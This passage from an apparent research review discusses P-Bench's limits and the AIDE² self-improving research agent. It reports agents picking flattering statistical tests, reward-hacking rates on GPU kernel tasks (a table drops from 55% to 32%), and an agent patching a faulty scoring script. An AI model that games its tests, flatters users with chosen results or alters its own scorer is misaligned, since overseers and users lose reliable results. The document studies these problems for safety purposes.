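P-Bench also measures skill, not resistance to temptation, since its questions are neutral and don't call for a compelling result. The researchers say that it doesn't cover corrections for running many tests, which is where Luna and the other agents went wrong. An agent could score well on P-Bench and then pick a flattering test for a user who wanted one, just as Claude Sonnet 5.5's good behaviour on the minimum wage data didn't carry over to the simulated trials. Nobody has tried Fisher-R1 on such a request.

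### Less reward hacking without selecting for it

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides perhaps the most encouraging evidence for trusting a system's own development. Its system, AIDE², rewrites the code of a research agent and keeps a rewrite if the new agent scores higher on a set of research tasks. In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

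The researchers then tested three agents from this lineage on a different task, writing GPU kernels. They counted a kernel as a case of reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster by itself but crashed or kept less than half of the speedup when used to train a real model.

| Agent | Reward hacking, out of 38 cases |
|---|---|
| Original | 21 (55%) |
| After 47 rewrite attempts | 15 (39%) |
| After 85 rewrite attempts | 12 (32%) |
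| Engineered by people | 15 (39%) |

The grade used to select these agents included no kernel tasks and no measure of reward hacking. The result therefore suggests that agents may become more honest as they get better at research, without anyone imposing honesty.

However, the cause of the drop is unknown. The seven accepted rewrites changed the agent's search strategy, memory and prompts, and Srikanth and colleagues say that the rates don't identify which changes mattered. One possible cause is a new line in the prompt that reminds the model that a private test will score its work and that it should prefer robust solutions. If that line explains the drop, the agent became more careful because of a warning about an outside scorer. Adding only that line to the original agent would test this. Another new feature, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, didn't help the agent choose better answers,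 since a replay showed that it never changed which solution the agent chose.

The drop may also reflect skill. A better programmer writes kernels that work in more settings, and an agent that speeds up fewer kernels has fewer chances to count as hacking. The step from 39% to 32% is only three cases, and all three agents come from a single run. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes the opposite tendency, with self-evolving agents drifting into reward hacking as they accumulate memories.

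AIDE² also operated under constraints. While working on a task, the agent saw only a public score. The grade that decided whether to keep a rewrite came from private held-out data, under a fixed budget and a selection rule that the agent couldn't edit. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current agent on the public score, so selecting by that score would have favoured them. The private grade never measured hacking on kernels, but it did penalise the closely related problem of solutions that did well on the public score and failed on the private data.

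One incident shows a drawback of sealing off the scorer. The scoring script for one task had a fault that made every test case crash if a single case failed. The final agent's code included a patch for it, and Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. An agent with no way to affect the scoring couldn't have made the repair. But the repair probably also raised the agent's score, so a self-interested agent would have had reason to make it too. If agents can report faults for someone else to fix, designers can get most of the benefit without giving them access to the scorer.

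Researchers could test whether the private grade caused the decline in reward hacking by repeating the run and selecting rewrites on the public score alone. They would need an outside measurement, such as the kernels' speed in real training, to tell whether reward hacking still fell. If it did, the case for relaxing the constraint would be much stronger.
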